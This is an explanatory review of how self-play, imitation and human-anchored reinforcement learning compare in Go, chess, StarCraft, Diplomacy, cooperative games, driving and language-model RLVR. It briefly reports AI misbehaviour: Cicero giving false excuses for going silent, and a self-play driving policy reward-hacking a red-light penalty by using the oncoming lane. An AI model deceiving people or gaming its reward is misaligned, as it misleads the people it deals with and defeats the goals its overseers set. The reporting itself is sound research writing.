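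Tesauro attributed some of self-play's success in backgammon to the dice, which he thought force a network into varied positions. In a game without chance, the network might settle on a terrible strategy that happens to work against itself. Even a very crude method works in backgammon, such as starting with a blank network, playing it against slightly altered copies and shifting it towards whichever copy wins. Go has no dice, so it was not obvious that self-play would work as well there.

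### How AlphaGo Zero taught itself Go

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which appeared in 2017, learned Go without any human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a cycle with four steps:

1. A neural network takes in a position and gives a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. At first its settings are random, so both are worthless.
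2. Before each move of a self-play game, the program explores 1,600 lines of play. It favours moves that have led to good positions so far, and moves that the network rates highly but the search has rarely tried. Whenever a line reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program updates the average value of every move on the way there.
3. The program chooses its move according to how often the search visited each one. Visits pile up on moves that still look good after examination, so this choice is usually much stronger than the network's own first guess.
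4. Training adjusts the network to predict the search's visits and the eventual winner. The improved network then guides the next searches.

Noise added to the network's move probabilities at the start of each search gives every legal move some chance of being tried. This provides some of the exploration that dice provide in backgammon.

The fourth step is a form of imitation in which the network copies the program's own search. DeepMind trained a second network of the same design to imitate people, using nearly the same formula but with the human's move in place of the search's visits. The two networks therefore differed mainly in what they copied. Unlike human demonstrations, which stay at one level, the search improves whenever the network does.

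### The Go imitator and its self-taught rivals

Silver and colleagues tested the imitator and two self-taught networks on professional games that none of them had trained on. The smaller self-taught network was the same size as the imitator.

| Network | Share of professional moves matched | Error in predicting the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Imitator, 3 days of training | 54.3% | 0.207 |
| Self-taught, 3 days | 49.0% | 0.177 |
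| Self-taught, larger, 40 days | 51.3% | 0.180 |

The program trained to imitate human experts was the best at predicting their moves, but the self-taught program became the stronger player within its first 24 hours of training. In backgammon 25 years earlier, the network that agreed more with experts had also been the weaker player.

Silver and colleagues suggest that AlphaGo Zero may have learned a strategy qualitatively different from human play. The move-match rates support this only weakly. A network trained without human games ranked the professional's move first about half the time, 3 to 5 percentage points less often than the network trained to imitate humans. The larger network, which was also the stronger player, matched professionals' moves more often than the smaller one did. This is evidence against the idea that a program must move steadily further from human play to improve.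 However, these rates are averages over all positions, so in a few positions the program could still play moves that no professional would consider.

On the second measure, both self-taught networks predicted the winners of games between people better than the imitator did. A network that called every game even would have an error of 0.25. This ranking comes from the manuscript's data table, although one sentence in the text contradicts the table and gives the imitator the advantage. The imitator was at a disadvantage because the researchers gave very little weight to predicting winners in its training, to stop it memorising the results of particular games.

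The imitator also learned from amateur games on an online server but was tested on professional ones. It predicted 60.4% of moves in amateur games it had not seen. An imitator trained on professional games would probably have matched professionals more closely and played better, so the experiment does not show how strong the best imitator of Go players could be.

### How much of the victory belonged to self-play

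After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. That version had learned partly from human games, but it also used an older network design. Silver and colleagues measured the effect of the design separately by training four kinds of network on the same games. A more modern type of network added over 600 Elo points, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. Combining the move and winner predictions in one network added about 600 more. Much of the 100–0 margin could therefore have come from the newer network design.

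AlphaGo Zero's match against AlphaGo Master was a fairer test of starting without human help. Master had the same kind of network, learning method and search, but its training began with imitating human games, and it used hand-made features. It had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals. After 40 days and 29 million games of self-play, the larger version of AlphaGo Zero beat Master 89–11. Evidently, a system can reach that level in Go without human examples. It is less certain whether those examples held Master back, since its features differed too.

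Both the imitator and the self-taught program used search during play, and much of their strength came from it. The larger version of AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 5,185 with search. Without search, when it simply played the move its network gave the highest probability, its rating was 3,055. That was slightly below the rating of the program that beat the European champion in 2015, which did use search.

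The program also had advantages that are rare in practical tasks. It had the complete rules, so it could simulate the consequences of any move without error, and its reward was exact.

### New corner sequences and late ladders

AlphaGo Zero rediscovered several traditional corner sequences, called joseki, within its first three days. After about 47 hours, the joseki it played most was a corner invasion also common among professionals. It later switched to a variation that people had not known. The evidence that this variation is good is indirect, since it comes from the wins of a program that plays it.

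Ladders are among the first things that people learn in Go, but AlphaGo Zero understood them only much later in its training, which surprised its developers. In a ladder, one player threatens to capture a group of stones on every move while the other keeps extending the group to escape, sometimes across the whole board. A beginner can follow the chase because each reply is forced. A teacher who saw a human student play sophisticated openings would assume that the student could read a ladder, but that assumption would have been wrong for a partly trained AlphaGo Zero. TD-Gammon had similar trouble with simple endgames. A self-taught system can be strong overall and still lack something that every competent person knows, because it did not learn things in the same order as people do.

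### Chess networks in 2026

More recent work in chess confirms that the source of the training data matters more than the type of network. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) used a single network design for two purposes. One version learned from human games on the website Lichess and matched 57.1% of human moves, a record. Another learned from the self-play games of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program in the tradition of AlphaGo Zero. This second version raised Leela's rating by more than 100 points and helped it win tournaments against Stockfish, generally considered the strongest chess program.

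Go developers also build separate networks for playing well and for predicting human moves. KataGo, a leading self-taught Go program, has a second network that predicts the moves of people of a given strength and era. *Matilda* (2026) uses this second network to make game search more human-like. Its usefulness suggests that the self-taught network does not already predict people well.

Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski studied what self-play adds when a program never searches (*Beyond Search-Imitation*, 2026). They started with a Leela network that had learned to imitate Leela's search, and trained it further on games it played against itself without looking ahead. After about 2,000 training steps, it solved 94.9% of 100,000 chess puzzles, up from 93.9%, and played about as well as before or slightly better.

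In most of the newly solved puzzles, the original network had come close to choosing the winning move. The winning move had been its second choice in 71% of its failures, and self-play moved some of these to first place. Self-play recovered no solution that the original network had given less than about a 5% probability. Without search, a network learns only from the moves it plays, so it is unlikely to learn a good move that it almost never tries. AlphaGo Zero's search could examine neglected moves and identify good ones. The chess run was short, and a penalty kept the network close to its starting point, so longer training or a weaker penalty might lead to more discoveries. But the result suggests that much of the novelty people credit to trial in board games depends on search during training.

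Without the penalty, self-play collapsed onto a single line of play, much as Tesauro had feared for games without dice. Miłosz and colleagues used the KL divergence in the opposite order from the usual human anchor, KL(h‖π) instead of KL(π‖h), where h is now the network that imitated the search. This penalty grows very large if training abandons any move that h rates as promising. With the usual order, the network concentrated about twice as strongly on a few moves and lost some of the hardest solutions.

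The team also trained a network on puzzles alone, which improved the most at solving puzzles but lost roughly 260 rating points in full games. Even in chess, where winning is an exact reward, a developer can make a program worse by rewarding something that only resembles good play.

### StarCraft, where trial alone failed

StarCraft II is a video game in which players gather resources, construct buildings and command armies in real time, without seeing everything their opponent does. DeepMind's AlphaStar had about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step and had to take thousands of them before either side won. According to the *AlphaStar* paper (2019), a system with no prior knowledge would have had almost no chance of finding a successful strategy.

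Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, give an example of why new strategies are hard to discover by trial. Suppose a policy has learned to fight with ground troops. If it tries building aircraft before it knows how to use them, it loses more often, so training steers it back to ground troops. To discover that aircraft are useful, it would have to carry out a long and precise series of actions by chance.

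AlphaStar therefore began by imitating human players. It learned first from 971,000 recorded games by players in roughly the top fifth, then from 16,000 games won by much stronger players, rated above 6,200. After this training, it had an average rating of 3,699 on the game's official server, above 84% of ranked players but far below the stronger group it had imitated.

AlphaStar then trained with reinforcement learning, which rewarded winning and used human data in two more ways. A KL penalty discouraged it from diverging from the imitation-trained policy, as in other human-anchored RL. It also sometimes received extra reward for following the construction order from a randomly chosen human game. After 44 days of training, its ratings ranged from 5,835 to 6,275, depending on which of the game's three races it played, and it ranked above 99.8% of players.

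Vinyals and colleagues tested how much the human data mattered by removing it piece by piece in a simpler setting, with one map, one race and limited training.

| Use of human data | Rating |
|---|---|
| None, trial only | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Trial, starting from the imitator | 1,020 |
| As above, plus a penalty for leaving the imitator | 1,400 |
| As above, plus strategies taken from human games | 1,540 |

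Learning by trial alone did worse than the game's built-in "Very Easy" opponent, which had a rating of 418. Starting from the imitator solved that problem but added only 84 points to the rating of imitation alone. The penalty for departing from the imitator's play added another 380 points. Most of the improvement after imitation therefore depended on keeping human strategies in play throughout training, not just at the start.

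Learning by trial alone might have gone further with far more computing time. Designers can also build human knowledge into a system without having it imitate experts. Vinyals and colleagues note that OpenAI Five, which beat a team of professionals at the video game Dota 2, relied on hand-made rewards and some hard-coded behaviour.

Although the anchor kept AlphaStar close to human play, it still played in ways that surprised an expert. Diego Schwimer, a professional player who advised the team, called its play "unimaginably unusual" and wondered how much of the game professionals had explored. Yet AlphaStar made little use of some inhuman abilities that its interface allowed, such as selecting any set of units anywhere on the map. Vinyals and colleagues attribute this to the human data. If they are right, the anchor reduced one kind of strangeness but still allowed new strategies, which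 counts against a strict trade-off between novelty and predictability. However, the evidence for novelty is thin because it comes mainly from the impressions of professionals who had helped with the project.

AlphaStar's developers also had to deal with a weakness of self-play. In StarCraft, one strategy can beat a second, which beats a third, which beats the first, so a system that trains only against its latest self can keep cycling through the same strategies. The developers added "exploiters", agents trained to find flaws in the main agents so that the main agents would learn to correct them. This made the main agents harder to beat, but the official ratings do not measure how many flaws remained. AlphaStar played under anonymous accounts, and its opponents could not study it over repeated games. Grzegorz Komincz, a professional who had lost five games to an earlier version, said that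 he could still spot some of the system's weaknesses.

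## Games and driving in which the machine must fit in with people

Backgammon, Go, chess and one-on-one StarCraft are two-player zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is always the other's loss. These games suit self-play unusually well because, if the sides start evenly matched, some strategy avoids losing on average against any opponent, and self-play can in principle find it without any information about people. For example, in a game where two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match and the other if they differ, a player who chooses at random with equal odds wins half the games on average against any opponent.

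Cooperation is different. Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road, and each can keep to their own left or their own right. Both receive the reward in this table:

| | Other driver keeps left | Other driver keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep left** | 1 | 0 |
| **Keep right** | 0 | 1 |

Two copies of a driving system earn the full reward if both always keep left or both always keep right. Because the reward is the same either way, chance events early in training decide which convention self-play settles on. If it settles on the left in a country where people keep right, the system will earn nothing on the road despite its perfect training record, and further self-play will not help. No strategy can guarantee more than half the full reward on average without knowledge of which side other drivers keep to.

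Human-anchored RL, which penalises departures from an imitation of people, can break the tie. Suppose people keep right 90% of the time. While both copies still choose at random, the two sides earn equal reward, so only the anchor affects the choice and the copies shift towards the right. Keeping right then earns more reward, which reinforces the shift. Even a weak anchor is enough if training starts from random play, but it may not be enough to undo an established convention. If one copy always keeps left, the best anchored policy for the other keeps right 77% of the time when β, the weight on the penalty, is 1, and less than 0.1% of the time when β is 0.1.

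### Cooks and card players

People's mistakes also matter more in cooperative games than in competitive ones. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, illustrate this with two small games. In the competitive game, the machine plans for a reward of 3 but gets 7 because the person makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, it plans for 8, but the person makes a mistake and both get 1.

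The team tested self-play in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen and score by delivering onion soups. For each of five kitchens, they recorded about 16 games between people and trained two models to imitate human play, using a separate half of the data for each. One model became the training partner of an RL agent, and the other stood in for people in tests. Self-play agents did very well with copies of themselves, but with the stand-in they struggled to match an agent trained only to imitate people. The RL agent that had trained with a human model did best with the stand-in.

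Sixty people then played all five kitchens, each with one type of agent. The agent trained with the human model scored higher than the self-play agents in three kitchens and about as well as the better of them in the other two. This advantage was smaller than in simulation, perhaps because people adapted to the self-play agents. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the self-play agents kept colliding with people until the people gave way. In another kitchen, they used only one of two pots and waited beside it while the person filled the other. These habits were strange at first but regular, and people learned to anticipate some of them during play.

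An RL agent that had trained with a model of people was therefore the best partner, ahead of the clone that copied them. In some kitchens, a person paired with this agent scored significantly more than two people together. A machine can use human data to better predict what others will do without copying how they play.

The cloned partner may also have helped simply by being less regular than a self-play agent. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely but could not rule it out. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) provides some evidence that variety helps. In a study with 25 people in the ring-shaped kitchen, an agent trained on diverse conventions was the only one of four to beat people's average score with an expert human partner. But varied training can still fail to cover what a particular person wants. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans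 Are Biased* (2023) describes an agent that ignored its partner's plan to make tomato soup and added onions, which made the soup worthless.

In the card game Hanabi, players cooperate by giving limited hints about cards that their partners hold but cannot see. Carroll and colleagues cite agents that learned to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card was safe to play. This convention was arbitrary, because the rules treat all colours alike and another training run could have settled on different ones. In 2020, Hengyuan Hu and colleagues proposed other-play, which randomly relabels interchangeable features such as colours between training partners, so that a code based on particular colours stops working. The method removes arbitrary conventions from self-play, but it cannot supply conventions that people share for historical reasons.

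### Diplomacy with and without human data

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players control European powers before the First World War and compete for 34 supply centres, which provide new units. Players reveal their orders simultaneously. A unit can support another player's unit, so players need allies even though only one can win outright. In the no-press version, they cannot talk and have to signal through their moves.

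Meta's agent DORA learned no-press Diplomacy from scratch through self-play and one-step lookahead. It became superhuman in a two-player version but played the full game poorly with anyone except copies of itself. In a mixed population of AI agents, DORA scored 13%, and a version that started from a model trained to imitate humans scored only slightly higher, at 15%. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, found that this version drifted away from human play as training continued. Starting from human play had not been enough alone for AlphaStar either.

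Before each turn, a planning method called piKL looks for orders that should do well against the other players' likely orders, with a penalty for departing from the choices of a model trained to imitate human players. Athul Paul Jacob and colleagues, who introduced piKL, found that it predicted people's moves at least as well as the imitation model did and played much better.

Bakhtin and colleagues built piKL into self-play to train an agent called Diplodocus. When Diplodocus works out what everyone may do, it uses a range of penalties for departing from human play, with strengths from 0.0001 to 0.1. It then chooses its own orders using the weakest penalty, except on the first turn. If one set of orders has an expected score a tenth of a percentage point higher than an alternative that humans are equally likely to play, the formula makes it only 1% more likely than the alternative at a strength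 of 0.1, but about 22,000 times more likely at 0.0001. Diplodocus therefore allows for players who stay close to human habits, but is almost free in its own choice among up to 30 candidates from its trained network.

In a 200-game tournament with 62 people, each game had six human players and one agent, and nobody knew which player was the agent. Four agents played 50 games each. The seven scores in a game add up to 100%, so an average player gets about 14.3%.

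| Agent | Use of human data | Average score | Rank among 43 regular participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | None | 13% | 32 |
| BRBot | Trained to beat clones of people | 23% | 6 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Anchor, sometimes very weak in training | 26% | 3 |
| Diplodocus-High | Anchor, stronger in training | 27% | 1 |

The standard errors were 3 to 4 percentage points, so the tournament could not establish that Diplodocus was better than BRBot or the best people. Its lead over DORA was much clearer. Three experts reviewed the games without knowing which agent was which. All three chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent and as the one they would most like to cooperate with.

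Bakhtin and colleagues also measured how often the trained networks' moves matched those people made in human games. Diplodocus-High's match rate stayed high as the agent became stronger, while DORA did far worse in both match rate and strength. Training with an anchor improved play while making it only slightly less like human play. But the researchers measured the network alone, without the search that chose the agent's actual orders with a very weak penalty.

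### An anchored player that still surprised experts

Markus Zijlstra, an expert Diplomacy player, described some of those orders to Dharna and colleagues. Germany traditionally relies on armies, but Diplodocus built mainly fleets early in the game and attacked Scandinavia. Fleets are nearly useless for defending Germany, so its border with France was exposed. Most French players did not attack, because they saw no threat in a naval Germany. The plan depended on people's reactions as much as on the map, which may be why an agent with a good model of people could find it.

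In another game, Diplodocus played England and abandoned its entire homeland, so it could not build new units. It later recaptured the homeland and finished in an extremely strong position. When Zijlstra played Austria, Diplodocus, playing Italy, moved into one of Austria's home centres, then repeatedly supported Austrian units for no tactical benefit. Zijlstra took this as an offer of alliance and lowered his guard, and Diplodocus then launched a crippling attack.

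Zijlstra has since adopted some of these ideas, such as giving up home centres to seize safer areas. He still avoids the full German opening, although he suspects it would improve his average, because he hates the thought of throwing away a game he would otherwise do well in. Dharna and colleagues attribute the difference to RL maximising the average result, while people often give extra weight to the worst one. A bold plan that scores 60% in half of all games and nothing in the rest averages 30%, which beats a plan that reliably scores 25%. A weak anchor does little to preserve a human preference for the reliable plan.

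These are one expert's recollections of striking games, so they cannot establish how often Diplodocus played this way. But they show that an anchored system can find strategies new to experts and take risks that experts have learned to avoid.

Zijlstra also helped develop Cicero, Meta's agent for the version of Diplomacy in which players negotiate in ordinary language. Its developers designed Cicero to send messages that matched its plans. When Cicero planned to act against a player, a filter rejected honest messages that would have hurt its position, so Cicero sent nothing. In the next round, it often wrote that it had not seen the player's message in time. Zijlstra presumes that Cicero learned this excuse from human players who had also gone silent. If so, the misleading excuse came from imitating people, although the developers had aimed for honesty.

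### Driving by imitation and correction

Road users have different destinations but need shared conventions to reach them safely. Developers of driving policies have mostly used imitation, which teaches those conventions but often handles unfamiliar situations poorly. Cornelisse and Vinitsky note in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning* that policies trained only by imitation often collide when several of them share a simulated road. In *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022), Yiren Lu and colleagues added reinforcement learning to imitation to make driving policies more robust in difficult situations.

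*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) compares cloning with DAgger, using a driver trained by self-play as the expert that corrects the learner. On HUGSIM, a simulated driving benchmark, the corrected learner scored 14.6 points more than the clone. Correcting only one car at a time gave 11.5 of those points, so most of the gain did not depend on having many learners interact. In one example, the clone failed to handle a braking car ahead because its training data contained few of the moments before a stop. The corrected learner slowed and steered safely around the car.

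### What GIGAFLOW's designers supplied

The strongest evidence that trial and error need not produce alien behaviour comes from Apple. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a driving policy in a simulator called GIGAFLOW, without any human demonstrations. One neural network controlled all the cars, cyclists and pedestrians, and drove 1.6 billion km in under ten days. It then beat the best specialised systems on three driving benchmarks without having trained on any of them. In a test of how realistically simulated drivers reproduce recorded traffic, it did better than several systems trained to predict human driving.

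However, the designers supplied a good deal of human knowledge in other forms.

| Behaviour | What the designers supplied |
|---|---|
| Driving in the right direction | Lane directions on the map and a reward for following them |
| Obeying red lights | A penalty for crossing, and lights that stayed red for at most 10 seconds |
| Driving smoothly | A penalty for uncomfortable acceleration and jerks |
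| Finding a route | Distances to the destination, calculated in advance |
| Caution near bad drivers | Some agents that occasionally failed to see other vehicles or braked without warning |

The ten-second limit compensated for a weakness of the reward. RL normally discounts later rewards, so a long wait can reduce the total reward more than the penalty for running the light does. By keeping waits short, the designers avoided training agents that otherwise followed traffic rules to run red lights. The finished policy also waited at the longer lights it occasionally encountered in the benchmarks.

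The reward had nine terms, and the designers varied most of their weights at random between agents. Some agents drove cautiously, some were likely to run red lights, and a few drove against the traffic. Each agent was given its own weights but not those of the others, so it had to cope with many kinds of driver.

In the narrow-road game, self-play determined whether agents kept left or right, whereas in GIGAFLOW the map and reward determined this in advance. GIGAFLOW's agents did learn other behaviour without a specific reward for it, including taking turns at merges and clearing gridlocks. GIGAFLOW is therefore good evidence that ordinary-looking driving does not require demonstrations, but much weaker evidence that it can emerge without human guidance.

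The tests also provide little evidence of how people would respond to the policy. In two benchmarks based on recorded traffic, simple rules controlled the other cars. In a separate simulation, the policy averaged over 3 million km between incidents, but it drove only among copies of itself, with weights that put safety first. The policy also received the positions and speeds of nearby road users directly, and *Pictura* (2026) notes that few if any on-board sensors could supply this information.

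A partial reproduction suggests that the details of the reward matter. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained smaller networks by a similar method on a map of Tartu, Estonia. On one set of routes in the driving simulator CARLA, their policies scored about 30 out of 100, against 93 for GIGAFLOW's. Some of the policies' red-light violations were reward hacking. The line that triggered the penalty covered only the lane entering the junction, and in about 16% of the violations they examined, the policy drove around it in the oncoming lane.

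The team deliberately set no penalty for ignoring stop signs, because most stop lines in Tartu mean "yield". The policy often yielded to other cars, but it often ignored the sign when no one else was there. In 14% of the stop-sign violations the team reviewed, it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation. The team's networks were about a tenth the size of GIGAFLOW's and had trained on a different map, so the missing penalty does not explain the whole gap. Still, the policy learned to follow the convention where this prevented collisions, but not where it was only a legal requirement.

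### Thirty minutes of human driving

Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) argue in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* that a small amount of human driving data can replace much of GIGAFLOW's hand-designed reward. Their reward was only +1 for reaching the destination and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. They first trained a model to imitate a small set of recorded human driving, then trained policies through about 63 years of simulated self-play, with a penalty for departing from the imitation model. They tested the policies in 10,000 new scenes in which the other road users followed recorded human paths.

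| Training | Human driving data | All collisions | At-fault collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, with fine-tuning | 52 days | 4.4% | 1.6% | 1.1% |
| Self-play alone | None | 2.7% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| Anchored self-play | 10 minutes | 3.9% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Anchored self-play | 30 minutes | 2.0% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Anchored self-play | 30 hours | 1.4% | 0.8% | 1.1% |

With half an hour of human driving data added to self-play, the at-fault collision rate was a third of that for self-play alone and less than half the imitator's. Far more data reduced these collisions little further. The narrow-road game suggests that so little data can be enough because the anchor only has to favour human conventions where several would work, and self-play can teach the rest. Some policies trained without the anchor squeezed through narrow gaps where the anchored ones waited for others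 to pass.

Recorded drivers cannot brake or swerve in response to the machine, so this test measures whether a policy fits around human behaviour, but not whether people could anticipate the policy. Realism scores do not measure this either, because they compare the machine's movements with human ones without having a person predict them. Applied Intuition's *SPACeR*, which anchors self-play to a large model of human driving, raised the realism score from about 0.70 for earlier self-play methods to 0.74.

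### When a human anchor costs performance

Anchoring a system to human behavior improves performance when success depends on conventions that the reward doesn't specify, as in Diplomacy and in driving with a simple reward. It can also help when good strategies are too rare to find by chance, as they were for AlphaStar. Neither reason applied to AlphaGo Zero in Go.

A poor anchor can make a policy worse even where conventions matter. When Cornelisse and colleagues anchored policies to only ten minutes of driving data, the policies caused fewer collisions than unanchored ones but were involved in more collisions overall. All the anchored policies also left the road more often, though still in fewer than 1.5% of scenes. A longer recording helps only to the extent that it contains good driving in the situations the policy will meet. *TerraZero* (2026) also objects that anchors tie a policy to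 recorded driving when self-play could explore beyond it. That objection is strongest where the reward already specifies what people need from the machine, as GIGAFLOW's designers tried to ensure.

In some applications, the machine needs to behave like a person. Racing engineers, for example, use simulated drivers to test changes to a car's suspension or aerodynamics. A simulated driver that sets a record by exploiting the simulator is useless to them because it does not show how a professional would handle the car. Plain imitation is also a problem because even a modest change to the car can create situations that the recordings of human drivers do not cover.

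*Behavior-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Credit Assignment for High-Performance Control* (Ju, Tauberschmidt and colleagues, 2026), from Porsche and the Technical University of Darmstadt, addresses both problems. Engineers set a minimum similarity to professional drivers, then train the policy to drive as fast as possible while meeting it. The weight on imitation adjusts automatically during training, so they don't have to guess a fixed penalty for departing from human driving. The policy also predicts its path over the next few moments, because entering a corner slightly too fast may not cause trouble until seconds later.

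The resulting policies drove competitive laps, and they were both faster and closer to the professionals' driving than the methods the team compared them with. When the team changed the car's set-up, the policies' driving changed in ways that matched professional drivers' feedback. Requiring the policies to drive more like the professionals cannot raise the best possible speed, because it only rules out policies. But a slower lap can be more useful to these engineers than a faster one if it predicts what a person would do.

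## What reward training adds to language models that first learned from human text

A language model has already imitated an enormous amount of human writing before reinforcement learning (RL) begins. If it then solves a problem it used to get wrong, RL may have taught it something new, or may only have made a solution it already produced occasionally more frequent. Researchers have disagreed since 2025 about which usually happens. If RL mostly brings out what a model learned from people, trial and error contributes much less to any original ideas the model has.

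### How RLVR works

RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR) repeats four steps:

1. The model writes several solutions to the same problem, for example eight.
2. A program checks each final answer, or runs the code against tests, and gives a reward of 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one.
3. Each solution receives a score called its advantage. In GRPO, a widely used method, this is the reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.
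4. Training makes the tokens of solutions with a positive advantage more likely, and the tokens of solutions with a negative advantage less likely.

If two of the eight solutions are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct solution has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. If the model solves a problem on 2% of tries, all eight solutions will be wrong 85% of the time. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that, with plain RLVR, a model therefore learns least from the problems that matter most for extending what it can do.

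### One try or many

A model's score depends on how many tries it gets. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each try, its chance of solving it within k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k. In practice, researchers draw a larger number of solutions, n, count the correct ones, c, and calculate the chance that a random k of them would include a correct one:

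pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n.

Suppose a base model solves problem A on 10% of tries and problem B on 2%. After RL, it solves A on 60% of tries and B never. The averages over the two problems are:

| Tries | Base model | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 30% |
| 8 | 36% | 50% |
| 14 | 51% | 50% |
| 64 | 86% | 50% |

The RL model is much better for someone who wants a single answer, but the base model is better for someone who can make 64 tries and check the answers automatically. The base model often suits people searching for new results, because they need only one success.

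### Where the base model overtakes

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in real models. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, they compared Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained by RLVR, on six sets of mathematics problems. They did the same for programming and for questions about images, where both versions had already been through supervised fine-tuning. The RL models did better on the first try, but the models they started from overtook them after tens or hundreds of tries. On the mathematics set Minerva, the largest base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 tries.

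Longer training made the difference larger. These are the results for a 7-billion-parameter model on competition problems that it had not trained on:

| Training steps | Solved on the first try | Solved within 256 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The last 300 training steps raised the score on the first try by about 3 points but lowered the score with 256 tries by more than 4. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American high-school competition, a base model solved 23 at least once, while its RL version solved only 19 of those 23 and no others. The RL model's average score was higher, so that score alone would not have revealed the four lost problems.

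The range of solvable problems did not narrow on another problem set, MATH500. Yue and colleagues trained models with six RL algorithms, and at 256 tries all six models solved slightly more problems than the base model (96.4% to 97.4%, against 96.2%), though there was little room for improvement. The study supports the claim that ordinary RLVR hardly widens the range of problems a model can solve more strongly than the claim that it always narrows that range.

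A correct answer after hundreds of tries may be a lucky guess. The team therefore read solutions to 25 school-level word problems that the base model rarely got right, and found at least one sound solution to 24 of them. But soundness can be hard to judge. The team prints one of the base model's competition solutions as correct, although it adds four numbers to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, then subtracts 805 instead of 905. The final answer is right because the two errors cancel out.

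Later work on a smaller model is consistent with the main finding. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) isolated 29 word problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got wrong before RL and right afterwards. The original model solved all 29 within 64 tries. Much of the improvement from a short period of RL was in the format of the answers, although longer training also modestly improved reasoning.

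In Yue and colleagues' study, imitation widened coverage, but trial and error did not. They tested a model trained by distillation, that is, trained to copy the reasoning of a much stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. The distilled model solved clearly more problems than the base model at every number of tries. However, the methods it learned were new only to that model, and DeepSeek-R1 had itself learned through large-scale RL.

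### Borrowing 4% of the words

If RL mainly changes how often a model picks solutions it could already produce, changing a few of its choices might reproduce most of the benefit. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* with Qwen3-4B-Base and an RL-trained version, using the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. RL had raised the share of problems solved on the first try from 10.0% to 19.3%.

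The team built a hybrid that runs both models at every token. When both models have the same most likely next token, the base model samples the next token as usual. When they differ, the hybrid uses the RL model's choice. The RL model supplied only about 4% of the tokens, but the hybrid solved 18.4% of problems on the first try, recovering 90.5% of the improvement from RL. Each token from the RL model also affects everything the base model writes after it. The hybrid's solutions were almost twice as long as the base model's and nearly as long as the RL model's.

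The RL model habitually starts with "Alright", and forcing the base model to do the same recovered 35% of the improvement. The later choices mattered more and were harder to describe. In a sample of successful solutions, about three quarters of the changes were ordinary differences in wording. The RL model also wrote "Wait" 5.7 times per solution, compared with 0.3 times for the base model. But when the researchers inserted "Wait" according to a fixed rule, the base model's score fell to 4.5%, so pausing to reconsider evidently helps only in the right places.

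Zhang and colleagues also tested whether RL only makes the base model's likely solutions even more likely. They produced that effect without RL by changing how they sampled from the base model. This helped a little on easier problems but gave no consistent gain on AIME. RL had apparently also changed which options were most likely at certain points.

With many tries, the hybrid did better than the RL model:

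| Model | Solved on the first try | Solved within 256 tries | Different openings in 16 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10.3% | 61.6% | 15.6 |
| RL | 19.8% | 61.4% | 3.2 |
| Hybrid | 19.0% | 67.5% | 9.7 |

The hybrid's lead over the RL model is statistically significant, but its lead over the base model falls just short of significance. Picking whole solutions at random from the two models, mostly from the RL model, solved only 61.5% of the problems within 256 tries. A system can therefore keep most of RL's accuracy gain while losing less variety, although running two models at once takes a lot of compute.

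The RL model's openings were far more uniform than the base model's, so anyone who had read a few of its solutions could guess how the next one would begin. This predictable phrasing was a poor guide to its final answers, which remained varied, with 8.0 different ones in 16 tries, compared with 9.4 for the base model.

### What would count as a new ability

A base model gives every possible token some probability, so in principle it could write any text, including a proof that nobody has found. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even a program choosing tokens at random would eventually produce a correct solution. If any chance of producing a solution counted as having the ability to solve the problem, no training could add an ability, so this standard is useless for judging what reward training adds.

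In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) proposes the more practical test of whether a model finds correct solutions within a feasible number of tries. Whether an ability counts as new then depends on how many tries are allowed. A model that fails 1,024 times in a row could still have a success rate as high as about 0.3% per try, at the usual 95% confidence level.

A calculation shows why the two sides can describe the same change differently. If a solution has 20 steps and the base model takes the right step half the time, it completes the solution about once in a million tries. If RL raises the chance of a right step to 95%, the model succeeds 36% of the time. RL has only shifted probability between steps that the model already took, but it has also turned a practically impossible task into one that takes about three tries on average.

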